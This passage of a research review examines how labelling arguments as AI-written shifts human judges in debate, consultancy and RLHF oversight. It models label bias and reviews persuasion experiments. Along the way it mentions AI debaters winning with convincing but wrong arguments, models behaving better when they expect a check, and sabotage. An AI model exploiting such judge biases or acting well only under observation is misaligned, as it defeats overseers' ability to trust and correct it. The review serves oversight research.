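# How labelling an argument as AI-generated affects human judges in oversight and debate protocols

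## What human judges do in AI oversight, and why the source of an argument might matter

In AI safety, scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor, often a person, check the work of a more capable AI. In many of these methods, a human judge reads arguments written by an AI and gives a verdict, a score or a preference. Judges usually know or can guess that a machine wrote the arguments, and decades of psychology research suggest that people weigh an argument partly by where they think it came from. If judges do this with AI-written arguments, their verdicts depend partly on the believed source and may mislead the developers who rely on them.

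People judge arguments in AI oversight because they cannot answer some questions unaided. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists several reasons why. People have biases, they lack specialist knowledge (deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may take both medicine and law), and some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more computation than a person can do in their head. But people can often follow an argument that they would never have come up with.

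In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) arrange tasks by how much help the human needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. People can't demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but they can still assess them. In harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, so a machine has to point them out. Its criticism may be flawed too, and so may the reply to it. Irving and colleagues propose debate as the natural limit of this sequence.

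### How each protocol uses the verdict

The most familiar use of human judges is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, where people score a model's outputs or rank them against each other. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the first model to earn high predicted scores. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training rewards a model for sounding truthful whether or not it is.

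A model writes a critique pointing out problems in an answer, and the judge reads both before scoring the answer. The score therefore depends partly on whether the judge believes the model.

In debate, two AI debaters each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win. In the original design, the debaters choose what to defend and may agree, but experimenters usually assign them opposing answers, one right and one wrong. After training, developers can use the first answer without running the debate, so the judge's influence may come mostly from how past verdicts shaped the model's behaviour.

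In consultancy, a single advisor argues to the judge for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is right half the time. Michael and colleagues used consultancy as a baseline for debate and describe it as a worst-case version of RLHF, because the advisor is openly adversarial whenever it is assigned the wrong answer. In open consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers. A judge who always trusted the advisor would score 50% in consultancy but would match the model's accuracy in open consultancy, which may be better than the judge could do alone.

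Debate is not yet a finished safety method, but governments and researchers still invest in it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), largely from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what would have to be true for debate training to support the claim that an AI research agent will not sabotage its company's work. The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

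### The assumption behind debate

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that, for debaters, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on vacation, one with Alaska and the other with Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of either point, but can weigh each one once a debater raises it. If the debaters are skilled, the line of argument they choose is also evidence about all the lines they left out.

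They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much work it takes to solve or check them. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm *H* that outputs yes or no. On its own, *H* can settle a question *q* only if the question is easy to solve (the class P). If one AI supplies an argument *x* for *H* to check, the reachable questions are those where some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true (the class NP). Add an opponent who replies with *y*, and the condition becomes

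∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

meaning that some opening argument wins against every possible reply. Each extra turn adds another layer. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play reaches PSPACE, a class that complexity theorists believe is much larger than NP.

In this analogy, *H* receives only the question and the statements. A human judge also has a belief about who or what made the statements, but the analogy omits this belief.

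Irving and colleagues called the central claim empirical and worried about the judge from the start. People show belief bias, a tendency to assess an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion rather than by whether its logic holds. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, an honest opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, selecting better ones and taking a majority vote, among other remedies. Voting is a weak remedy for a bias that most judges share. Irving and Askell note that a majority vote can turn weakly good judgments into strong ones but can also make weakly bad judgments worse.

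Irving and Askell also warn more generally that they expect debate to amplify a judge's tendencies, good or bad. A biased judge could still reach unbiased verdicts by giving up biases when a debater exposes them. But if the judge welcomes whatever confirms a bias, debaters would be rewarded for appealing to it, and their best strategy might be a malicious one that wins with "convincing but wrong arguments". Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, though they call this an intuition and did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

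Irving and Askell proposed experiments with human debaters because the language models of 2019 could not yet debate. In their requirements for a good experiment, they warn against human "tells", such as tone of voice, that would help a judge catch a lying person but not a lying machine. They do not mention that the judges would know the debaters were human. Michael and colleagues later ran their main experiment with human debaters, many of them from a university debate team. Judges' accuracy in such a study carries over to AI debaters only if judges treat human and AI arguments alike.

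*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal judge as someone who starts neutral and does not know which side the untrusted model favours. Real judges may assume that the model is very capable because they are being paid to evaluate it. The paper adds that researchers have rarely studied such biases in scalable oversight, despite a large literature on them elsewhere.

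### What psychologists found about sources

Research on how an argument's source affects its persuasiveness began well before computers gave advice. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics and varied the name printed at the end. One article, on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some readers and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Across all four topics, the net share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position was 23.0% with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. For the submarine article, it was 36% with Oppenheimer's name and zero with *Pravda*'s.

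The students scored about equally on a quiz about the facts in the articles, whichever source they had seen, so the distrustful readers had understood the text but not accepted it. Four weeks later the gap in opinion had nearly closed, as trusted sources became less persuasive and distrusted ones more so. This is the classic evidence for source credibility, the idea that a message persuades more when its audience thinks the source is expert and trustworthy. The experiment could not show whether trust made anyone more accurate, since each topic had one article for and one against. It also had no neutral condition, as Hovland and Weiss acknowledged, so the gap might have arisen because trusted names increased persuasion, distrusted names reduced it, or both. An experiment that compares only "AI" and "human" labels on the same argument has the same ambiguity.

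By the 1990s psychologists were studying how people respond to arguments from a machine. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) showed 84 people advice attributed either to a human or to an expert system, a program built to reason like a specialist. When the arguments were the same, people thought the expert systems were more objective and rational than the humans. A follow-up, *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999), tested incorrect advice and found that 36 of 71 participants agreed with the system every time. Those 36 reported less mental effort and remembered less than the other participants.

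Researchers who studied cockpits and control rooms called this kind of over-reliance automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of checking the evidence themselves. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that prompted them about events. The aid gave no prompt for six of 100 events and a wrong instruction for six others, and Skitka had told the students that it was fallible while their gauges were always right. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

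The students who had the aid underestimated its reliability, rating it at roughly 82% when the true figure was 94%, so an inflated view of the machine does not seem to explain their errors. They also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students who had no aid.

Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and then to choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. Participants who had first seen how the model's past forecasts turned out, including its mistakes, chose the model less often than those who had not. Yet 83% of those who watched both the model and the human saw the model do better. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error on the business-school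 task and 90–97% more on a second task about airline passengers. The researchers called this pattern algorithm aversion and attributed it to people losing confidence faster in a machine than in a person after seeing each make mistakes.

Many later writers took this as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, objected that in the same studies, people who had not seen the model perform picked it more often than the human. Their own first experiment is much closer to a test of labels. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed all of them the same advice (163 pounds), and attributed it either to an algorithm or to other people. The measure was weight on advice:

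weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then moved to 152 would score 0.45, which was the average when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. When it was labelled as coming from a person, the average was 0.30, which corresponds to moving only to 149. The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between an algorithm and their own judgment. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

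More recent work with chatbots also suggests that people tend to trust AI advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report that participants trusted AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. But the advisors argued in their own words, so the gap reflects differences in their arguments as well as whether they were AI or human.

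### Opposite predictions for a judge

Suppose an oversight team shows judges the same argument but tells some that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. This attribution is the source label, and any change in judgment when only the label changes is a label effect. Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that judges will give less weight to an argument labelled as AI-generated (aversion), at least if they have seen the model make errors. Logg and colleagues' results suggest that judges will give it more weight (deference). Work on automation bias also suggests deference, though it compared people with and without a machine and did not vary labels. Source credibility predicts only that judges will give more weight to sources they trust, not which sources they will trust.

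None of these experiments closely matches an oversight judge's situation. The judge may know that the model makes mistakes and may be lying, which resembles the conditions for aversion, but may also believe that the model knows far more than anyone in the room. Most of the older studies also used numbers or alarms, whereas an AI debater gives reasons. A judge can check these reasons, but they can also make the judge less careful. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* points out that a fluent explanation may seem credible even when its reasoning is weak.

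Whether a judge's leaning towards or away from AI advice does harm also depends on how good the advice is. Logg and colleagues' participants gained by moving towards the algorithm's figure because it was close to the pictured person's actual weight of 164 pounds. Skitka's students did better overall with an aid that was usually right, and made mistakes mainly when it failed. A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time would not give them enough good advice to make up for the bad. Anyone who relies on human judges therefore needs to know which way judges lean when they believe an argument comes from an AI, and whether that leaning makes their verdicts less accurate.

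## Telling a harmful label bias from a sensible use of the label

To find out which way judges lean, an experimenter has to change what they believe about an argument's source without changing the argument. Changing the source label can do this, but the label may differ from both the actual source (the person or machine that wrote the argument) and the believed source (who or what the judge thinks wrote it, based on the label, the writing style or a guess).

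Labels usually change people's beliefs about who wrote a message, but people also form these beliefs without a label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed Americans AI-written messages about public policy and attributed them to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert, or to nobody. 94.6% of those shown the AI label believed it, as did 89.3% of those shown the false human label. With no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. An unlabelled group therefore has mixed beliefs about authorship, so it can't serve as a baseline of people with no belief.

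Asking people how much they believe an AI contributed to a text isn't enough either. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked readers with machine-learning experience to rate research abstracts. Readers could not reliably tell how much an AI had contributed, yet their ratings varied with their beliefs about it. When readers have to guess, their opinion of the text may shape their belief about its source, since someone who finds an abstract vague may conclude that a machine wrote it. Only randomly assigned labels rule this out.

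The text also has to stay the same, which it did not in Jones and colleagues' comparison of AI and human advisors. Honest labels cause the same problem, because the AI and human labels appear on different texts. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023), young adults rated 15 AI-written messages about vaping and 15 tweets by people, and one group saw a true label on each. If this group had rated both kinds equally, the labels might have made no difference, or the AI messages might have been half a point better and lost half a point to the label. The study could separate these possibilities because a second group rated the same texts without labels. Its ratings show the gap between the two kinds of text, and any change in that gap in the labelled group comes from the labels.

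Another solution is to combine each actual source with each label, so that some labels are false and the label's effect can be separated from the source's. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed viewers AI-generated and real portraits with an AI label, a human label or no label, and recorded the viewers' brain activity. Brain responses did not clearly differ between AI-generated and real faces, but they varied with the label.

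### When the label is fair evidence

A label can reasonably change how a judge rates an argument. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that a source's reliability is evidence, and that anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, should use it. Critical thinking textbooks, by contrast, have traditionally treated appeals to a source's authority and attacks on its credibility as fallacies. In one of the paper's experiments, some people read a claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, then learned that the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. It would be reasonable for them to take that difference into account.

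Suppose a judge knows that an AI is right on 75% of questions of a certain kind. Before reading its argument, the judge should put the odds that its answer is right at 3 to 1. The judge should then use Bayes' rule to multiply those odds by the strength of the evidence in the argument. If the argument seems neither convincing nor suspicious, the odds stay at 3 to 1. If it contains a flaw that is three times as common in arguments for wrong answers as in arguments for right ones, the odds fall to even, and the judge should still not reject the answer outright. Recchia and colleagues put judges in roughly this position by telling them that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy on the questions was 75%.

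How far to lean also depends on what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for people who check AI-assisted work:

β* = [Pr(true) / Pr(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)].

The checker should object only if the evidence is at least β* times as likely when the statement is an error as when it is true. The first ratio is the odds that a statement is true. In the second ratio, V_CR is the value of leaving a true statement alone, C_FA is the harm of wrongly changing one, V_H is the value of catching an error and C_M is the harm of missing one. If the AI is right 75% of the time and the stakes are equal on both sides, β* is 3. If the stakes are three times as high when the statement is an error, β* falls to 1 and the checker should not lean towards the AI at all. A team looking for sabotage may well be in this position.

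In ordinary consultancy, the AI is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, so the AI label gives the judge no evidence about which answer is right. The same is true of a debate in which the experimenter assigns the sides at random, whether the debaters are two AIs or an AI and a human. Leaning towards or away from the AI because of its label is an error in these protocols, although it could be sensible in open consultancy.

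The 75% figure has to come from questions whose answers somebody knows, but scalable oversight is meant for questions that people cannot settle alone. A model's record may not carry over to those questions, especially if the model behaves better when it expects a check. The source can also affect how strongly a good argument supports its conclusion. If a model can write an equally convincing case for either answer, a convincing case from that model is weak evidence. *Argument content and argument source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) explores how a Bayesian approach can account for both an argument and its source, and Collins and colleagues note that the two interact because Bayes' rule multiplies them. A judge may therefore have good reason to discount polished reasoning from a skilled persuader, beyond any general lean for or against the source.

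These considerations suggest calling a label effect harmful when it moves a judge's reliance on the AI away from the appropriate level. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines that level as how often a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would follow the AI when it disagrees with the human. A label bias can therefore make a judge rely on the AI too much or too little, and a judge who ignores an informative label also departs from the appropriate level.

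### A model of the verdict

A simple model makes it possible to work out what a given lean does to accuracy. It uses log-odds, which for a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and each further step up adds less to the percentage. The model has one term for the merits of the arguments and one for the label:

log-odds of a correct verdict = merits + label.

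The merits term is positive if judges can tell right from wrong better than chance. The label term is positive when the label pushes the judge towards the right answer and negative when it pushes towards the wrong one. Both terms are in log-odds, so multiplying odds becomes adding, and a known record of 3 to 1 corresponds to ln 3, or about 1.1. In the examples below, the merits term is 1.0, so judges are right 73% of the time when the label has no effect.

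Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, fitted a similar model to human verdicts on AI-written debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or length. That side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, or about 0.35 in log-odds if judges would otherwise have split evenly. The study did not vary source labels, but its result suggests that a bias of 0.3 or 0.4 is realistic in a debate.

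A label can affect either term of the model. In a response shift, it moves verdicts for or against a source by the same amount whether the source is right or wrong. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports something close to this. An AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of news headlines by 2.66 percentage points, for true and false headlines alike. A label can also change the merits term by changing sensitivity, which is how well judges separate right arguments from wrong ones.

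The distinction comes from signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity, or how well a person tells signal from noise, as *d*′, and response tendency as a criterion, *c*, which is roughly where the person draws the line between yes and no. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single accuracy score cannot distinguish the two. In the study, AI models checked another model's recommendations, some of which came with a detailed account of how that model had supposedly verified its answer. The checkers caught at least 99% of the errors with or without the account. But the most susceptible checker wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one, so the account made it more likely to reject recommendations without making it better at finding mistakes.

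The merits term and the lean can be estimated from how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on people who received advice from an AI. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. In log-odds, these rates are −0.66 and −1.39. The merits term is half the distance between them, about 0.36, and the lean is their midpoint, about −1.0. People in these datasets were poor at telling good advice from bad and very reluctant to switch. Much of that reluctance may be attachment to their own first answer, which should not count as a label effect.

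### Where a constant penalty cancels

Suppose judges are averse to AI arguments and take 0.4 off the log-odds of any side that they believe an AI wrote. In a debate between two AIs, the right side loses 0.4 and so does the wrong side:

(1.0 − 0.4) + 0.4 = 1.0.

Judges may think poorly of both debaters, but they have to choose one, so the penalty cancels and they are still right 73% of the time.

In a debate between a human and an AI, the same penalty applies only to the AI. When the AI is right, the log-odds of a correct verdict are 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and accuracy is 65%. When the human is right, they are 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, and accuracy is 80%. If each is right half the time, average accuracy is about 72%, only a point lower than without the penalty. An experimenter who looked only at the average could conclude that the label was harmless, even though an honest AI would lose 35% of its debates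 and an honest human only 20%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on human–AI interaction, which often reports accuracy and agreement with the AI but not whether a design has changed how much evidence people require.

Irving and Askell's warning about majority votes applies here. With merits of 1.0, a large panel of independent judges would nearly always reach the right verdict. On a closer question, with merits of 0.3, only about 48% of judges would pick the AI when it was right, so a large panel would usually reach the wrong verdict in those cases. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* similarly distinguishes noise in human answers, which a protocol can overcome by collecting enough of them, from systematic error, which needs a separate remedy.

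The cancellation also applies to reward models that developers fit to pairwise choices. These usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ for a prompt *x* depends on the difference between their scores:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. If both answers come from an AI and judges take a constant *k* off each, the difference is

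(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *k*) − (*r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *k*) = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂).

If a judge lowers the score of every AI answer by the same amount, the difference between any two AI answers' scores stays the same. The probability of choosing each answer is also unchanged, so the penalty does not affect the data. Training the reward model amounts to logistic regression on these score differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). More generally, comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026). A developer who collects choices between pairs of AI answers therefore does not need to worry about a uniform dislike of AI.

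This protection disappears if some of the answers come from people. The penalty then affects every comparison between a human answer and an AI answer, and the reward model may learn to give text a lower score for looking machine-written.

It is also weaker when judges rate answers one at a time. A uniform penalty lowers every AI answer's rating equally, so fewer may pass if the developer keeps only answers above a fixed mark. A penalty that varies by prompt, perhaps because judges distrust AI more on medical questions, can also change which answers a developer selects from a large pool. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures the effect of such shifts, though not in a study of labels. For each prompt, the researchers subtracted an amount from the scores that six reward models had given, which left the ranking of answers to that prompt unchanged. When they then kept the top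 30% of answers across all prompts, the average helpfulness of these answers was 0.07 to 0.33 points lower than with the original scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.

### A single AI advisor

With only one advisor, no second argument offsets the label's effect. Suppose judges defer to the AI, and this adds 0.8 to the log-odds of accepting its advice. When the AI is right, the merits of its advice contribute 1.0, so the log-odds are 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8. When it is wrong, the merits contribute −1.0, so the log-odds are −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2.

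| | No lean | Lean of 0.8 towards the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 73% | 86% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 27% | 45% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right half the time | 73% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right three quarters of the time | 73% | 78% |

The judge behaves identically in the last two rows. Deference raises accuracy by 13 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 18 when the AI is wrong, so it helps overall once the AI is right more than about 59% of the time. It makes verdicts worse in consultancy but improves them in open consultancy with a model that is right 75% of the time, where the deference is smaller than the 1.1 that the model's record justifies. Berger and colleagues also conclude, from their own signal detection model, that taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. In one of their datasets,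 on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, and people would have done better just by accepting more of its advice.

However, better accuracy does not always mean better oversight. The judge who reaches 78% also accepts 45% of wrong advice, up from 27%. A judge who accepted all advice would score 75%, which beats the 73% of a judge who weighed only the merits. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call this extreme protocol OpenTrust in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* and point out that it amounts to no oversight.

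The agent score difference is a proposed measure of how much a protocol rewards an AI for telling the truth. It is the logarithm of the judge's probability for the true answer when the AI argues for it, minus the logarithm of the judge's probability for the false answer when the AI argues for that. If a judge believed a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference would be 0.29. With the acceptance rates in the table as those probabilities, the lean of 0.8 cuts the difference from 1.00 to 0.65, however often the AI is right. Someone who only wants good answers from a mostly reliable model could welcome this lean, but it should be more worrying to someone who uses the verdicts to train the model or catch it lying.

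### When the label changes how closely people read

So far the label has only added or subtracted a constant. It could also make judges read more carefully, for instance because they expect an AI to make things up. If this raised the merits term from 1.0 to 1.5, accuracy in a debate between two AIs would rise from 73% to 82%, even though both sides carried the same label. If the label made judges complacent and the merits term fell to 0.5, accuracy would drop to 62%. Collins and colleagues describe a similar effect in older research on persuasion. People tended to think longer about a claim that came from several sources, which made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so.

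Judges could also become both harsher on the AI and more careful. In a debate between a human and an AI, a penalty of 0.4 combined with merits of 1.5 gives 75% accuracy when the AI is right and 87% when the human is right. Both figures exceed the original 73%, even though the judges are biased against the AI. Removing the label might make the verdicts fairer but less accurate.

Debates between two AIs are useful for detecting such changes, because a constant penalty applies equally to both debaters and cannot affect the result. If judges who know that both debaters are AIs are more or less accurate than judges who don't, the label has probably changed how they weigh the arguments. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that labels can do this. In that study, labels changed people's ratings of comments with faulty reasoning but not of sound ones.

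## Whether labels change what people come to believe

A judge may rate an argument lower because an AI wrote it and still accept its conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ratings of political messages did not reliably correspond to how much the messages changed their minds. Debate and consultancy depend on what the judge believes at the end, so the most relevant experiments measure people's opinions before and after an argument and test whether the change depends on the source label.

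### The same message under three labels

Gallegos and colleagues ran the simplest test of this kind. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to rate their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, then showed them a message of about 100 words supporting it and asked again. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. Each participant saw one of four proposals: that geoengineering is too risky to consider, that importing drugs endangers safety controls and the domestic industry, that college athletes should earn salaries, or that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. The researchers chose issues on which few people have firm views so that the messages could shift opinions.

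Each message came with the AI-expert label, the human-expert label or no label. To make the labels more convincing, Gallegos and colleagues had participants pick a number from 1 to 10 to choose which AI model or which expert they would hear from.

The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. The shift was 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Of the people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the lack of a significant difference. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was, how confident they felt in their opinion, or how willing they were to share the message.

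A non-significant difference doesn't rule out a real effect, so the confidence intervals matter more than a finding of "no effect". The table gives the difference in opinion change between the first label and the second, in points on the 100-point scale, adjusted for the policy and people's starting opinions.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label vs human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
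| AI label vs no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| Human label vs no label | 1.16 | −0.69 to 3.00 |
| AI vs human label, believers only | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |
| AI label vs no label, believers only | −0.09 | −1.96 to 1.78 |
| AI vs human label, older participants | −3.13 | −5.80 to −0.46 |

The first row shows that the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the message's effect by more than 2.9 points compared with the human label, or about 27% of the shift seen with that label. The second shows that adding an AI label to an anonymous message is unlikely to have reduced its effect by more than 1.7 points or increased it by more than 2.0. The researchers chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. The data rule out a large average effect, but they are consistent with the AI label removing a tenth or even a fifth of a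 message's persuasive force.

The earlier examples of a biased judge used a penalty of 0.4 in log-odds, which would move a judge who starts at 50% by about 10 percentage points. An average effect of that size would lie far outside the intervals for the full sample, though the comparison is loose because agreement with a policy is not the same as the probability that an answer is right.

Analysing only the people who believed the label excludes those it could hardly have affected, but it also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Gallegos and colleagues dropped 57 disbelievers from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group. If people who doubted the human label tended to be those who found the message unconvincing, dropping them would make the human label look more persuasive than it was.

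Age seemed to affect how participants responded to the label, while political party, education, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI did not. Older participants changed their views about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that was barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.044). The finding needs replication, but a team that recruits senior specialists as judges would have reason to check for this effect.

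An average effect near zero could also result from opposite reactions cancelling out, with some people trusting an argument more when it is labelled as AI-generated and others trusting it less. In a protocol with one judge per question, verdicts would then depend on who was judging.

Labels may matter more when the content's value depends on its source. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded that event, whereas a reader can weigh the reasons in an argument no matter who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their messages may have stayed persuasive despite the labels because they relied on facts and logic. A label may do more to weaken an AI debater's case when the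 debater reports facts the judge cannot check, because the judge then has to trust the debater as well as follow the argument.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Two experiments varied the label in live conversations, where people could object and get a reply. Both followed a design by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which a participant describes a conspiracy theory they believe and a chatbot argues against it with evidence tailored to their reasons.

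In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people chat with GPT-4o, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". About half discussed a conspiracy theory and the rest discussed some other belief that most experts reject. On a 100-point scale, confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. Instructing the model to sound more human made no significant difference either.

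The contrast between the labels was weaker than in the policy experiment, because "expert" does not have to mean a person. Among people told their partner was an expert, 45% later wrote something showing they thought the partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues also report that their data favoured a simpler statistical model over the full one by a factor of about 518,000. The simpler model leaves out six terms (the label, the tone and every interaction involving them), so this factor does not measure the evidence about the label alone.

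Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a clear label effect with a similar design. People in the US and UK with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines argued about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. The model had the same instructions under both labels, including one to write like a human.

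Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by 5.9 points more with the human label (95% confidence interval for the difference: 2.6 to 9.2). The researchers had expected the AI label to help, since people might feel less judged by a machine and less need to defend themselves. People who saw the AI label thought their partner was less neutral, and in a statistical analysis this perception accounted for about two thirds of the gap. However, the researchers asked about neutrality after the conversation, so people may have called their partner neutral because it had persuaded them.

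The size of the effect is doubtful because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, roughly a third of those who had the human label and finished the study. The people who remained may have been unusually easy to convince. In the extreme case that none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would reduce the average fall with the human label from 13 points to about 9, and the gap between the labels to less than 2 points. Such exclusions do not always produce a label effect, though, since Boissin and colleagues still found no significant one when they left out the people who had detected the AI.

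Ballot and colleagues also suggest that the studies' results may differ because health matters more to people personally than most conspiracy theories do, or because public attitudes to chatbots soured between the studies. Some other research on corrections also suggests an aversion to AI. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper by Goel and others in which AI-written corrections of false claims were more persuasive when people thought a human expert had written them.

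### Which human the AI is compared with

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports effects in the opposite direction. In its experiments, people received a message that argued against their existing view and was attributed to either a named AI model or a human source. When a message about vaccination was attributed to Google's Bard rather than a social media influencer, people were more receptive to the opposing view, more willing to share the message and more interested in learning more. Attributing a message about gun control to Google's PaLM 2 rather than an advocacy group also increased receptiveness, and it made people feel slightly warmer towards the other side (40.5 against 36.0 on a "feeling thermometer").

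People can be receptive to an argument without accepting it, and Lu and colleagues call their evidence of attitude change preliminary. Human sources such as influencers and advocacy groups have an obvious interest in persuading people, so the results may reflect distrust of them more than trust in AI. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because they had no unlabelled message for comparison. Hovland and Weiss's comparison of Oppenheimer with *Pravda* had the same problem.

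Lu and colleagues tried fairer comparisons with a message about universal healthcare, but measured only people's impressions of the source. People thought ChatGPT was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than either another study participant or an expert on the topic. The gap in perceived persuasive intent was larger for the expert (6.54 against 5.26 for ChatGPT) than for the fellow participant (5.59 against 5.17). Perhaps people expect an expert who disagrees with them to have an agenda.

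Perceived neutrality may help to reconcile these findings with Ballot and colleagues' results. An AI can seem impartial beside an advocacy group but biased beside a trainee journalist who wants to practise talking about difficult subjects. If so, the effect of an AI label may depend on the human source it is compared with, and an oversight team should be wary of applying a figure from a study that used a different one. For example, the judge of a debate between an AI and a person may know that the person earns a bonus for winning. The AI could then seem more neutral, even though its developers trained it to win too.

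### What people hear about the AI

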